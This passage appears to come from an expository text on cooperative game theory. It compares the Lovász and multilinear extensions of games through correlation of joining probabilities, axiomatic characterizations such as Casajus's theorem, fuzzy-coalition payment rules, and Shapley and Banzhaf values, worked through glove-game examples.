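Multiplying every coordinate by the same number r ≥ 0 keeps the players in order and multiplies the thickness of every layer by r. Hence L(rx) = r · L(x), a property called positive homogeneity. This argument doesn't cover negative r, which would reverse the order. The multilinear extension F is not positively homogeneous in general. In the glove game, for example, F(t, t, t) = 2t² − t³, while L(t, t, t) = t.

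Positive homogeneity also gives L sensible values outside the cube. In the two-player game where F fell to −1.8 at (3, 3), L(3, 3) = 3 · v(N) = 3. More generally, if adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, raising a coordinate never lowers L, because it can only add players to the coalition at each threshold.

Adding the same amount b to every coordinate adds a layer of thickness b that every player reaches, so L rises by b · v(N). For a capacity, this means that if no coordinate changes by more than 0.05, L changes by at most 0.05, however many players there are. F has no such bound. In the ten-player unanimity game, lowering every coordinate from 1 to 0.95 lowers L from 1 to 0.95, but F from 1 to about 0.60.

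L is also additive for some pairs of vectors. Two vectors x and z are comonotone if they never rank two players in opposite ways, meaning that no players i and j have xᵢ > xⱼ and zᵢ < zⱼ. For comonotone vectors,

L(x + z) = L(x) + L(z).

To prove this, sort the players by x + z, from highest to lowest, and suppose i comes before j. If xᵢ were lower than xⱼ, then zᵢ would have to be higher than zⱼ, so the two vectors would rank i and j in opposite ways, contrary to assumption. So xᵢ is at least xⱼ, and by the same argument zᵢ is at least zⱼ. The same order therefore sorts x, z and x + z, so all three have the same marginal vector. The extension's value at each is the dot product with that vector, and the dot product is additive.

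In the glove game, (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) are comonotone, so their values under L add: L is 0.2 and 0.3 at these points, and 0.5 at their sum (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The points (0.4, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.4) rank players 2 and 3 in opposite orders. L is 0.4 at each, but at their sum (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) it is still 0.4 rather than 0.8, because the two right gloves are substitutes. L can also be larger at the sum than the two values added together. It is 0 at (0.4, 0, 0) and at (0, 0.4, 0), but 0.4 at their sum, where players 1 and 2 can trade.

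Couceiro and Marichal (2011), in *Axiomatizations of Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions*, show that comonotone additivity is equivalent to a requirement that looks weaker. When a vector is cut at some level c into a lower piece with coordinates min(xᵢ, c) and an upper piece with whatever is left, the value of the vector must be the sum of the values of the two pieces.

The two pieces are always comonotone, so comonotone additivity implies this requirement. Conversely, repeated cuts split any vector into its layers. The layers of two comonotone vectors belong to the same nested coalitions, and the requirement makes the function additive in the thickness of each layer, so its value at the sum of the two vectors is the sum of its values at each. Comonotone additivity almost fully describes L, since David Schmeidler proved that every continuous function with this property is the extension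 of some game.

### The cost of evaluating L

Evaluating L at a vector requires sorting its n coordinates, which takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and looking up at most n worths. With 50 players, that is at most 50 worths, compared with about 10¹⁵ for Owen's formula. Players with equal coordinates enter together, so only one worth is needed for each distinct positive value among the coordinates. When all coordinates are different, the worths of the nested coalitions also give the gradient.

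The difference matters most when each worth takes a lot of computation, as in Liu and colleagues' application, where each one requires a training run. With 20 input features, computing an exact value of L would take at most 20 runs, while an exact value of F would take about a million.

L is quick to evaluate because most coalitions don't affect its value at a given vector. At (0.6, 0.9, 0.3), it depends only on the worths of {2}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}. If players 1 and 3 could no longer trade without player 2, L would still be 0.6, but F would fall by 0.018, the probability that only players 1 and 3 join.

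## Same joining probabilities, different correlation

Player i joins with probability xᵢ under both extensions, but the participation vector doesn't determine which players join together. F and L make different assumptions about this, and for some games one of them gives the highest or lowest expected worth possible with those probabilities.

### Random coalitions with given joining probabilities

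Let P be a probability distribution over coalitions. It matches the vector x if every player i joins with probability xᵢ:

Σ P(S) = xᵢ, summed over all coalitions S that contain i.

The expected worth under P is Σ P(S) · v(S). *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (Husić, Koh and colleagues, 2022) defines an extension as a continuous function whose value at every x is the expected worth under some matching distribution. At the corner for a coalition S, the only matching distribution is the one that always produces S, so every extension equals v(S) there.

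If at least two coordinates lie strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many distributions match x. Statisticians call the set of all joint distributions with given individual distributions a Fréchet class, as Puccetti and Wang (2015) explain in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*. With two players, the only number left to choose is the probability p that both join, and the expected worth is

x₁ · v({1}) + x₂ · v({2}) + p · d({1,2}).

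The value of p can lie anywhere from max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to min(x₁, x₂). F uses x₁x₂, and L uses the upper end of the range.

With more players, a coalition T's dividend d(T) counts exactly when all its members join, so the expected worth is Σ d(T) · P(all of T join). Knowing this probability for every pair is not enough to determine the expected worth. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) studies distributions in which any two players are independent but larger groups need not be. In the glove game at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each pair then joins with probability 1/4, but the probability q that all three join can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The expected worth is 0.5 − q, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.5. Full independence sets q to 1/8 and gives F = 0.375.

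Some functions that agree with v at the corners are not expected worths. Tanino considers a third function, which multiplies each dividend d(T) by max(0, Σ xᵢ − |T| + 1), where the sum runs over the members of T. This is the lowest possible probability that all members of T join. Suppose every nonempty coalition of three players has worth 1, so that the dividends are 1 for each single player, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) Tanino's function equals 1.5, which can't be an expected worth because no coalition is worth more than 1. The function uses probability 0 for both members of each pair joining, which is possible for any one pair but not for all three pairs at once.

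### Two distributions that ignore the game

L is the expected worth of a coalition drawn from a chain distribution, where one of any two coalitions that can form contains the other. Dughmi notes that only one chain distribution gives the players the joining probabilities x.

To see why, take any matching chain distribution and two players with xᵢ ≥ xⱼ. Player j never joins without player i. If some possible coalition A contained j but not i, any possible coalition B containing i couldn't lie inside A, so A would lie inside B and B would contain j too. Player j would then join whenever i does, and also when A forms, so xⱼ would be greater than xᵢ. It follows that players with equal coordinates always join together, and that the possible coalitions are the groups Sₖ of the k players with the highest coordinates. Sₖ forms when the k-th player joins and the next one does not, which has probability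 aₖ − aₖ₊₁, the layer thickness in the formula for L.

Dughmi calls the distributions behind F and L "oblivious" because they depend on x but not on v. Both give the same average number of players, Σ xᵢ, as must any distribution in which each player i joins with probability xᵢ, but their spreads differ. If ten players each join with probability 1/2, the average is five in both cases. When the players join independently, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and all ten join with probability 1/1,024. With a common threshold, either all ten join or nobody does, each with probability 1/2.

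Planners who assume independence can therefore be badly wrong about costs. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, give an example with n customers in which the best decision under independent demand has an expected cost of n. If instead either all customers demand service or none do, each with probability 1/2, the same decision has an expected cost of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1. For 20 customers, that is 524,307 instead of 20.

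### The highest and lowest expected worth

The concave closure v⁺(x) is the highest expected worth over all distributions that match x, and the convex closure v⁻(x) is the lowest. F and L each use one matching distribution, so for every game and every x,

v⁻(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ v⁺(x) and v⁻(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ v⁺(x).

Both closures are optimal values of linear programs, as Matsuda and Takemura (2018) set out in *Game-theoretic derivation of upper hedging prices of multivariate contingent claims and submodularity*. The unknowns are the 2ⁿ probabilities P(S), with one equality constraint for each player and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. There is always an optimal distribution that gives positive probability to at most n + 1 coalitions. A full chain from ∅ to N also has n + 1 coalitions, but the coalitions in the optimal distribution need not be nested.

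The names come from the geometric definition of v⁺ as the lowest concave function on the cube that is nowhere below v at the corners. Dughmi compares it to a blanket laid over the graph of v and pulled down until taut. The two definitions agree. If we use the best distributions for two vectors x and y with probability 1/2 each, the mixture matches the midpoint of x and y, so v⁺ at the midpoint is at least the average of v⁺(x) and v⁺(y). The same argument with other weights shows that v⁺ is concave. Now suppose g is any concave function that is nowhere below v at the corners. Because g is concave and x is the average of the corners weighted by P(S), g(x) is at least the same weighted average of g at the corners, which is at least Σ P(S) · v(S). This holds for every matching P, so g(x) ≥ v⁺(x).

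Both v⁻ and v⁺ can be found by comparing v with affine functions, which are linear functions plus a constant. Iyer and Bilmes (2015) show in *Polyhedral aspects of Submodularity, Convexity and Concavity* that v⁻(x) is the highest value at x of any affine function that never exceeds v at the corners. Likewise, v⁺(x) is the lowest value at x of any affine function that is never below v at the corners. The value at x of any function of this second kind is therefore an upper bound on the expected worth under every matching distribution.

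### Uncrossing two coalitions

For a supermodular game, the chain distribution attains v⁺. The proof turns a distribution into the chain distribution by changing two coalitions at a time. Dughmi gives this proof for submodular functions, where the inequalities are reversed.

Two coalitions A and B cross if neither contains the other. Suppose a matching distribution P gives both positive probability, and let ε be the smaller of P(A) and P(B). We can then move probability ε from A to the union A ∪ B, and ε from B to the intersection A ∩ B.

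No player's joining probability changes. A player in both A and B is also in both the union and the intersection. A player in only one of them is in the union but not the intersection, and a player in neither is in neither of the new coalitions. The expected worth changes by

ε · (v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) − v(A) − v(B)),

which is at least 0 because the game is supermodular.

This step could repeat forever with smaller and smaller ε, so the proof needs a measure of progress. Dughmi uses the average of |S|², the square of the coalition's size. If a players are in A only, b in B only and c in both, the step raises this average by

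ε · ((a + b + c)² + c² − (a + c)² − (b + c)²) = 2εab.

The increase is positive, because a and b are both at least 1 when A and B cross.

Because the matching distributions form a closed and bounded set, some distribution has the largest average of |S|² among those with the highest expected worth. If two of its possible coalitions crossed, uncrossing them would give a matching distribution with at least as high an expected worth and a larger average of |S|², which is impossible. So it is a chain distribution. Only one chain distribution matches x, and its expected worth is L(x), so L = v⁺.

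In a submodular game, uncrossing never raises the expected worth, so the same argument shows that L = v⁻. The common threshold is therefore the correlation with the highest expected worth when players are complements throughout, and the lowest when they are substitutes throughout.

Bach (2015), in *Submodular Functions: from Discrete to Continuous Domains*, extends the submodular result to players who choose from more than two levels, or from a continuous range. Each player then has a probability distribution over levels, and a single random threshold picks a level from every distribution at once. Bach obtains the result from optimal transport, the study of joint distributions that minimise the expected value of a given function when the individual distributions are fixed. For games in which adding members never lowers the worth, *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete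 Optimization* (2019) proves that L stays close to v⁻ when violations of submodularity are small.

### Which extension is larger

Because F can't exceed v⁺ or fall below v⁻,

- L(x) ≥ F(x) for every x if the game is supermodular;
- L(x) ≤ F(x) for every x if the game is submodular.

Tanino proves the first inequality only for games with no negative dividends. In that case it follows directly from the dividend forms, since a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them. But many supermodular games have negative dividends. Suppose that in any coalition formed from three partners, one member must mind the office and each of the others earns 1, so that v(S) = |S| − 1 for every nonempty coalition S. A partner adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to any other, so the game is supermodular, but its three-player dividend is 2 − 3 = −1. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), L is 1 and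 F is 0.625, so L ≥ F, as uncrossing guarantees.

Vondrák (2011), in *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems*, gives a shorter proof of the submodular inequality, which he believed nobody had published before. In the supermodular version, the players decide independently whether to join, one after another, starting with the highest coordinate. The k-th player joins with probability aₖ. Those who have already joined are a subset of the k − 1 earlier players, so the k-th player contributes at most what they would add to all k − 1. Summing the expected contributions gives F ≤ Σ mᵢxᵢ = L. This argument compares L only with independent joining, while uncrossing compares it with every distribution that has the same joining probabilities.

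Vondrák also considers a hybrid that splits the players into two groups, each sharing one threshold, with the two thresholds independent. Its value is at least L and at most F for a submodular game, and at least F and at most L for a supermodular one. If two of the office partners share a threshold and the third has a separate one, the expected worth at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.75, between 0.625 and 1.

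The inequalities also identify the games. If a game is not supermodular, some players i and j are substitutes alongside some coalition S. Let the members of S join for certain, i and j with probability 1/2 each, and nobody else. L averages v(S) and v(S ∪ {i,j}), while F gives weight 1/4 to each of the four coalitions that i and j can produce. Hence

L − F = ¼ · (v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)),

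which is negative for substitutes. L is therefore at least F on the whole cube only if the game is supermodular, and by the same calculation it is at most F on the whole cube only if the game is submodular. The two extensions coincide everywhere only when the game is additive.

### Both orders in the glove game

The glove game is neither supermodular nor submodular, so neither extension can be the larger one everywhere. Two vectors are enough to show the reversal:

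| Vector | Distribution | Possible coalitions | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Common threshold (L) | {1,2,3} and {1}, 1/2 each | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Independent (F) | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, 1/4 each | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Highest worth (v⁺) | {1,2} and {1,3}, 1/2 each | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Common threshold (L) | {1,2,3} and ∅, 1/2 each | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Independent (F) | All eight, 1/8 each | 0.375 |
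| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Lowest worth (v⁻) | {1} and {2,3}, 1/2 each | 0 |

At (1, 0.5, 0.5), the left glove is always present, so only the correlation between the two right gloves matters. The expected worth is highest when exactly one right glove is present each time, because a pair then always forms. Uncrossing {1,2} and {1,3} gives the common-threshold arrangement and halves the expected worth. L is the lowest possible value here because a pair forms whenever player 2 joins.

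At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a right glove is present under the common threshold whenever the left one is. No other correlation gives a higher expected value, because player 1 is present only half the time. So L equals the convex closure at the first vector and the concave closure at the second. With x₂ and x₃ fixed at 0.5, L is larger than F = 0.75x₁ for x₁ between 0 and 2/3, the two are equal at 2/3, and F is larger after that.

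The closures of this game have short formulas:

v⁺(x) = min(x₁, x₂ + x₃) and v⁻(x) = max(0, x₁ + max(x₂, x₃) − 1).

Both x₁ and x₂ + x₃ are at least v at every corner, so v⁺ can't exceed either of them. It equals the smaller one, min(x₁, x₂ + x₃). A distribution attains this value if the two right-glove holders are in the same coalition as rarely as possible and player 1 is with at least one of them as often as possible. The same formula gives the number of pairs that fractional quantities of gloves would make, which links v⁺ to the utility functions of market games.

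### Why keeping players apart is harder

In finance, the same maximum over correlations determines a price. Matsuda and Takemura ask how much capital the seller of an option needs to cover the payoff in every outcome, when the seller can also trade the underlying assets. In a single round of trading, each asset either rises or falls by a known amount. The assets are the players, and the ones that rise form the coalition. The required capital is the highest expected payoff over all distributions in which each asset's expected change is 0. This condition fixes each asset's probability of rising but not the correlation between assets, so the required capital is the concave closure of the payoff, evaluated at those probabilities.

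Suppose two assets are both priced at 100 and will each rise or fall by 10. An option on the minimum pays the amount by which the lower price exceeds 100, so it pays 10 if both rise, which is a supermodular payoff. The seller needs 5, the expected payoff when the assets always move together, compared with 2.5 if they move independently. An option on the maximum pays 10 if at least one asset rises, which is a submodular payoff. The seller needs 10, the expected payoff when the assets always move in opposite directions, compared with 7.5 under independence.

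With three or more assets, the chain distribution still gives the price of the option on the minimum. Matsuda and Takemura have no closed formula for the option on the maximum, and the calculation becomes intractable as the number of assets grows. Any number of players can join under one threshold, but there is no equally general way to keep them apart. Puccetti and Wang report the same asymmetry in statistics, where researchers agree on the strongest form of positive dependence but have several competing notions of the strongest negative dependence for more than two variables.

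Suppose three players each join with probability 1/2. If player 1 never joins with player 2 or player 3, then players 2 and 3 always join together. The best distribution for a submodular game may therefore depend on which players are the closest substitutes, so no single distribution attains v⁺ for every such game. Ramachandra contrasts this with F, whose distribution does not depend on the game. F remains useful for maximisation because v⁺ is NP-hard to compute in general, and F is always at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of v⁺ when the game is submodular and worths never fall as members join.

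## Partial participation: which requirements single out each extension

When the coordinates are probabilities, choosing between F and L means choosing how the players' participation is correlated. Coordinates can also be amounts of time, capital or support. There may then be no random events to correlate, and the analyst has to decide directly what a partly committed coalition can earn. One method is to list the properties a sensible rule should have and see which rules have all of them.

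Aubin's *Cooperative Fuzzy Games* (1981) calls the coordinate xᵢ player i's "rate of participation" in a fuzzy coalition. *Shapley mappings and the cumulative value for n-person games with fuzzy coalitions* (Butnariu and Kroupa, 2007) traces the idea to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who used "ideal sets" as a technical tool for games with infinitely many players. Aubin then studied partial participation for its own sake.

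F and L can differ only when at least two players participate partially. If only one does, both extensions interpolate linearly between the worth of the coalition of full participants and its worth once that player fully joins.

### Extensions through unanimity games

Suppose a rule extends every game and is linear in the game, so that the extension of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their extensions. Every game is a sum of unanimity games weighted by dividends, so, as Tanino points out, the extension of v must be

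Σ d(T) · f_T(x), summed over all nonempty T ⊆ N,

where f_T is the rule's extension of the unanimity game u_T. Conversely, any functions f_T that match the unanimity games at the corners give a linear rule. To design one, we only have to say how much a task yields when it needs every member of T and they commit the amounts in x.

If f_T is the product of the members' coordinates, the rule gives F. This suits a task with several essential parts, where each member i works on one part and succeeds with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. Two members with coordinates of 0.5 and 0.8 then complete the task with probability 0.4.

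If f_T is the minimum, the rule gives L. This suits production from inputs in fixed proportions, which economists call a Leontief technology. A workshop with half of the frames and 80 per cent of the wheels for a batch of bicycles can build only half the batch, and more wheels would not increase its output.

### Casajus's theorem

A carrier of a game is a coalition C such that v(S) = v(S ∩ C) for every coalition S, so players outside C never affect the worth of any coalition. In the unanimity game u_T, T is a carrier. In the glove game, the only carrier is the full set of three owners, since each affects the worth of some coalition.

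Casajus (2021), in *Extension operators for TU games and the Lovász extension*, proves that L is the only rule with these five properties:

- **Linearity in the game:** the extension of a weighted sum of games is the weighted sum of their extensions.
- **Homogeneity:** multiplying every commitment by r ≥ 0 multiplies the worth by r.
- **Agreement at the corners:** if the members of S commit fully and nobody else commits anything, the worth is v(S).
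- **Carriers:** the commitments of players outside a carrier do not affect the worth.
- **Monotonicity:** if adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, raising a commitment never lowers the extended worth.

L has all five properties. The carrier property follows from L's dividend form, because a coalition with a member outside a carrier has a dividend of 0.

To prove that no other rule has these properties, we only need to show that f_T must be the minimum, since linearity then determines the extension of every other game. If T has a single member k, the carrier property lets us set everyone else's commitment to 0, and homogeneity gives f_T(x) = xₖ.

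For a larger T, let m be the lowest commitment in T. By monotonicity, f_T(x) is at least the value when each member of T commits exactly m and everyone else commits nothing. By homogeneity, that value is m times the worth at the corner for T. The worth there is 1, so f_T(x) ≥ m.

For the opposite inequality, take any member k of T. If k commits nothing, f_T is 0, because monotonicity keeps it between the worths of the empty coalition and of everyone except k, and both are 0. Now consider the game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains k or all the other members of T. This game equals u_{k} + u_{T∖{k}} − u_T, so its extension is

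xₖ + f_{T∖{k}}(x) − f_T(x).

Adding members never lowers a coalition's worth in this game, so its extension can't fall as xₖ rises from 0. The first term rises by xₖ, the second stays the same because k is outside the carrier T∖{k}, and the subtracted term rises from 0 to f_T(x). So f_T(x) is at most xₖ. This holds for every k in T, so f_T(x) is at most m, and therefore equals m.

This proof applies homogeneity only to coalitions whose members all commit the same share, so it would be enough to assume that the members of S earn r · v(S) when each commits a share r and nobody else takes part.

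### Rules that fail one requirement

F satisfies every premise except homogeneity. In the two-player unanimity game, F(t, t) = t², so halving both commitments cuts the worth to a quarter. To obtain F instead of L, we can replace homogeneity with linearity in each coordinate, which means that the worth changes at a constant rate when one player's commitment changes and the others stay fixed. By Owen's uniqueness theorem, this condition and agreement at the corners determine F, and the other three properties follow. No extension can satisfy both homogeneity and linearity in each coordinate for every game, because linearity in each coordinate gives x₁x₂ in the two-player unanimity game, which is not proportional to the commitments when they change together.

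An early rule by Butnariu fails only monotonicity. It groups players whose commitments are exactly equal, multiplies each group's worth by its common level, and adds the results. In the two-player unanimity game, the worth is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) but drops to 0 at (0.5, 0.6), because the players are no longer in the same group. In *A Solution Concept in Cooperative Fuzzy Games*, Tsurumi, Tanino and Inuiguchi (1998) looked for a more natural class of games in which this could not happen, and arrived at L. According to Tanino, they did so independently of Lovász.

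Butnariu and Kroupa later generalised the rule by replacing the level t with a weight w(t), where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. They split each group's worth among its members using the Shapley value and prove that player i's average payoff over the whole cube is v({i}) times the average of w. This payoff does not depend on what the player could earn with others, because two commitments drawn at random are almost never exactly equal, so the rule almost never counts any cooperation. All three glove owners would average 0, which is a serious objection to using the rule for a market.

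The theorem fails without the carrier property. For two players, let the extension equal L when x₁ ≥ x₂. When x₁ < x₂, replace x₁ with √(x₁x₂) before computing L. This rule has the other four properties. But suppose player 1 alone earns 1 and player 2 contributes nothing to any coalition. With player 1's participation fixed at 0.25, raising player 2's from 0.25 to 1 doubles the worth from 0.25 to 0.5.

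Linearity in the game is more debatable. Aubin's own extension is the smallest positively homogeneous function that is at least v at every corner and never gives two fuzzy coalitions less together than apart. On unanimity games it equals the minimum, as L does. For the glove game it is the concave closure, min(x₁, x₂ + x₃), which is larger than L at (1, 0.5, 0.5). This function is homogeneous, agrees with v at every corner and never falls as a commitment rises, so linearity is the only requirement that excludes it.

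It also describes a sensible arrangement. If player 1 stays all day and the owners of the right gloves each stay for half a day, one can take the morning and the other the afternoon. Under L, both come in the morning. Linearity rules out taking turns because, under linearity, the worth of the market is built from tasks that each need a fixed set of people.

### When half the commitment should earn half the worth

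The best argument for homogeneity concerns time. If the players all work the same hours, and nothing carries over from morning to afternoon, each half-day should earn half the worth of a full day. The same reasoning applies to a consortium that can run its plant at any scale with no loss of efficiency, so that 40 per cent of every firm's capacity gives 40 per cent of the output.

The argument fails if the work has a fixed cost. Suppose two partners take in 14 in a full day and pay 4 to open the workshop, which leaves 10. In half a day they take in 7 and still pay 4, which leaves 3 instead of 5. The argument also fails if the players do not keep the same hours. If two people independently choose half of the day's hours at random, they overlap for a quarter of the day on average. If the job needs both of them, F gives the right expected output even though each person's commitment is an amount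 of time.

*Fuzzy Clan Games and Bi-monotonic Allocation Rules* (Tijs, Brânzei and colleagues, 2002) describes situations that fit neither extension. Members of a clan are either fully in or fully out, while other players can participate to any degree. In one example, a single clan member and one worker together produce √x₁ when the worker commits a fraction x₁ of full time. A quarter-time worker therefore produces half the full output, perhaps because the most valuable work comes first. When both players are restricted to full or no participation, this is the two-player unanimity game, for which F and L both give 0.25 with a quarter-time worker.

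They also describe a vote in which a bill passes if every clan member fully supports it and the other members' levels of support add up to at least a fixed threshold. Suppose the only clan member fully supports the bill, and the support of the three other members must total at least 2. If each of the three gives 0.7, the total is 2.1 and the bill passes, so the worth is 1. L gives 0.7 and F gives 0.784. Halving the three levels lowers the total to 1.05 and the worth to 0.

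Both examples begin with a function on partial coalitions instead of deriving one from v. The corner worths contain no information about fixed costs, diminishing returns or pooled support, so an analyst who knows about such effects has to add them.

A simple way to add diminishing returns is to apply a weight function w to each commitment before computing L. With w(t) = √t, this reproduces the worker example exactly. With w(t) = t², the two-player unanimity game has worth 0.25 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). F also gives 0.25 at the first point but gives 0.5 at the second, so F is not just L with a different scale for effort. In multicriteria evaluation, the corresponding issue is whether rescaling all the scores should rescale the overall mark.

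### The maximum and the average

Casajus also considers extensions based on constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production functions. With equal weights, this family runs from the minimum through the geometric mean and the average to the maximum. Its members differ in how easily one input can replace another, from not at all for the minimum to one for one for the average. Casajus and Kramm (2022), in *The Dual Lovász-Shapley Value and the Shapley2 Value*, report that only the minimum, the average and the maximum satisfy the carrier and monotonicity requirements.

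The geometric mean shows how the other candidates fail. In the two-player unanimity game, √(x₁x₂) increases with both players' commitments and agrees with v at the corners. But in the game where the players earn 1 whether they work alone or together, it gives x₁ + x₂ − √(x₁x₂). With player 2 fully committed, this output falls from 1 to 0.84 when player 1's commitment rises from 0 to 0.04.

The maximum and the average avoid this problem, but they do not agree with v at the corners. When T has two members and only one takes part, u_T should be worth 0, but the maximum gives 1 and the average gives 1/2.

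| Rule for the two-player unanimity game | Worth at (0.5, 0.5) | Worth at (0.5, 0.6) | Worth at (1, 0) | Requirement that the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (L) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Product (F) | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | Homogeneity |
| Equal levels (Butnariu) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Monotonicity |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | Monotonicity, in other games |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Agreement at the corners |
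| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | Agreement at the corners |

Casajus and Kramm call the rule based on the maximum the dual Lovász extension operator. It multiplies each dividend by the largest coordinate in its coalition. The result is the Lovász extension of the dual game, so at the corner for S it equals what the full set of players would lose if S left. In the glove game it is max(x₁, min(x₂, x₃)). The owner of the left glove alone has worth 1 because the market earns nothing without that glove.

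The Shapley extension operator uses the average. It splits each dividend equally, as the Shapley value φ does, and so gives Σ φᵢ · xᵢ. For the glove game, this sum is (4x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6. At the corner for {1,2} it equals 5/6, although players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together.

Both operators give v(N) when everyone commits fully. For smaller coalitions, they measure a group's contribution to the full set of players, not what the group could earn by itself. These two quantities can be equal, as in the three-player majority game. A pair wins alone, and the remaining player loses without it. A single player loses alone, and the other two still win without that player. The game is its own dual, so the maximum and the minimum lead to the same extension. The Shapley operator agrees with v at every corner only if the game is additive.

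### Sharing the worth of a fuzzy coalition

*A Shapley function on a class of cooperative fuzzy games* (Tsurumi, Tanino and Inuiguchi, 2001) introduces a rule for dividing L(x), the worth of a fuzzy coalition x, among its members. In each layer of x, the rule pays the players who reach that layer their Shapley values in the game restricted to them, multiplied by the layer's thickness.

At (0.6, 0.9, 0.3), all three glove owners are present for the first 0.3 of the day. Their Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), so they receive 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. For the next 0.3 only players 1 and 2 are present, and they receive 0.15 each. Player 2 then stays alone and earns nothing. The totals are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, which sum to L = 0.6.

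Tanino gives the same rule in terms of dividends:

gᵢ(x) = Σ (d(T)/|T|) · min xⱼ, summed over all coalitions T that contain i,

where the minimum runs over the members j of T. If we replace the minimum with the product, the formula divides F(x) instead. The three owners then receive 0.306, 0.216 and 0.036, a total of 0.558.

Tsurumi, Tanino and Inuiguchi (2001), in *協力ファジィゲームにおける Shapley 関数の公理について*, prove that four axioms allow no other way of dividing L(x) when worths are non-negative and separate coalitions never lose by merging:

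- The payments sum to the worth, and a player who commits nothing receives nothing.
- Removing commitments that never affect the worth leaves every payment unchanged.
- Interchangeable players receive the same payment.
- The payments for a sum of two games are the sums of the payments for each.

Under L, the worth of the unanimity game on T depends only on m, the lowest commitment level in T, so the second axiom allows us to cut every member of T down to m and everyone else to 0. The members of T are then interchangeable and share m equally. Additivity extends the result to other games. If a dividend is negative, we first move its term to the other side of the equation, so that both sides are sums of unanimity games with positive weights.

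Some players may find a consequence of the second axiom unfair. In the two-player unanimity game at (0.5, 1), each player receives 0.25, although player 2 commits twice as much as player 1. The Lovász–Shapley value, which treats coordinates as population sizes, would give all 0.5 to player 1 because player 1 is the scarcer input.

Tsurumi and colleagues also derive the payments g(x) as the Shapley value of an ordinary game in which each player commits either all of xᵢ or nothing. For the glove owners, {1,2} earns 0.6 in this game, {1,3} earns 0.3 and all three earn 0.6, which gives the same payments as before. This derivation shows that if adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, no player loses by committing more, because a larger xᵢ cannot lower that player's marginal contributions.

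However, a player can be paid less when someone else commits for longer. If player 3 stays until 0.6 instead of 0.3, the market still earns 0.6, but player 2's payment falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Player 3's payment rises to 0.1 and player 1's rises to 0.4, because player 1 now has two possible partners the whole time the left glove is available. Tanino proves that nobody can lose in this way when no dividend is negative.

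## Shapley and Banzhaf values: derivation and computation in large games

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average what a player adds to coalitions of the other players. With n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, and *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) puts the practical limit for checking them all at about 30 players. Both values are also averages of derivatives of the extensions, which gives short proofs and makes it possible to estimate the values for voting bodies with hundreds of members.

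### Random arrival times

Suppose each player arrives at a time drawn uniformly and independently from [0, 1]. All n! arrival orders are then equally likely, so player i's Shapley value is the expected amount that i adds to the coalition's worth on arrival.

Suppose player i arrives at time t. Each of the others has already arrived with probability t, independently, so i's expected contribution is the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point (t, …, t). Averaging over t gives the diagonal formula of Owen:

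φᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ(t, …, t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

The factorials in the usual formula for the Shapley value come from the same integral. The players who arrive before i are exactly the s members of S with probability t^s · (1 − t)^(n − 1 − s). Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, integrate this over t and get s! · (n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight on S in the Shapley formula. Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, use unanimity games instead. In the unanimity game u_T, the derivative for a member of T is t^(|T| − 1) on the diagonal, which integrates to 1/|T|, so the members share the dividend equally.

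In the glove game, player 1's derivative on the diagonal is 2t − t², which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For players 2 and 3 it is t(1 − t), which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. The values sum to 1 because the derivatives add up to the rate at which F rises along the diagonal, from 0 to v(N) = 1.

If we multiply the rate at which F rises along the diagonal by −ln t, which puts more weight on early times, the integral is the potential of the game, a single number that falls by exactly φᵢ when player i leaves, as Casajus and Huettner explain. The potential of the glove game is 2/3. It is 0 without player 1 and 1/2 without player 2, so the differences again give φ₁ = 2/3 and φ₂ = 1/6.

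### The centre of the cube

At (1/2, …, 1/2), every coalition of the n − 1 other players has the same probability, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the derivative there is player i's average contribution over these coalitions, which is the Banzhaf value. Setting t = 1/2 in the glove game's derivatives gives (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). The sum of the derivatives is the rate at which F rises along the diagonal, 4t − 3t², which is 5/4 at the centre but averages 1 over the whole diagonal.

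The Shapley and Banzhaf values weight coalition sizes differently. The coalition that player i joins is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1 under the Shapley value, but usually contains about half of the other players under the Banzhaf value. With 100 other players, the chance that it contains between 40 and 60 of them is 21/101, or about 21 per cent, under the Shapley value and about 96 per cent under the Banzhaf value.

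### Averaging the gradients over the cube

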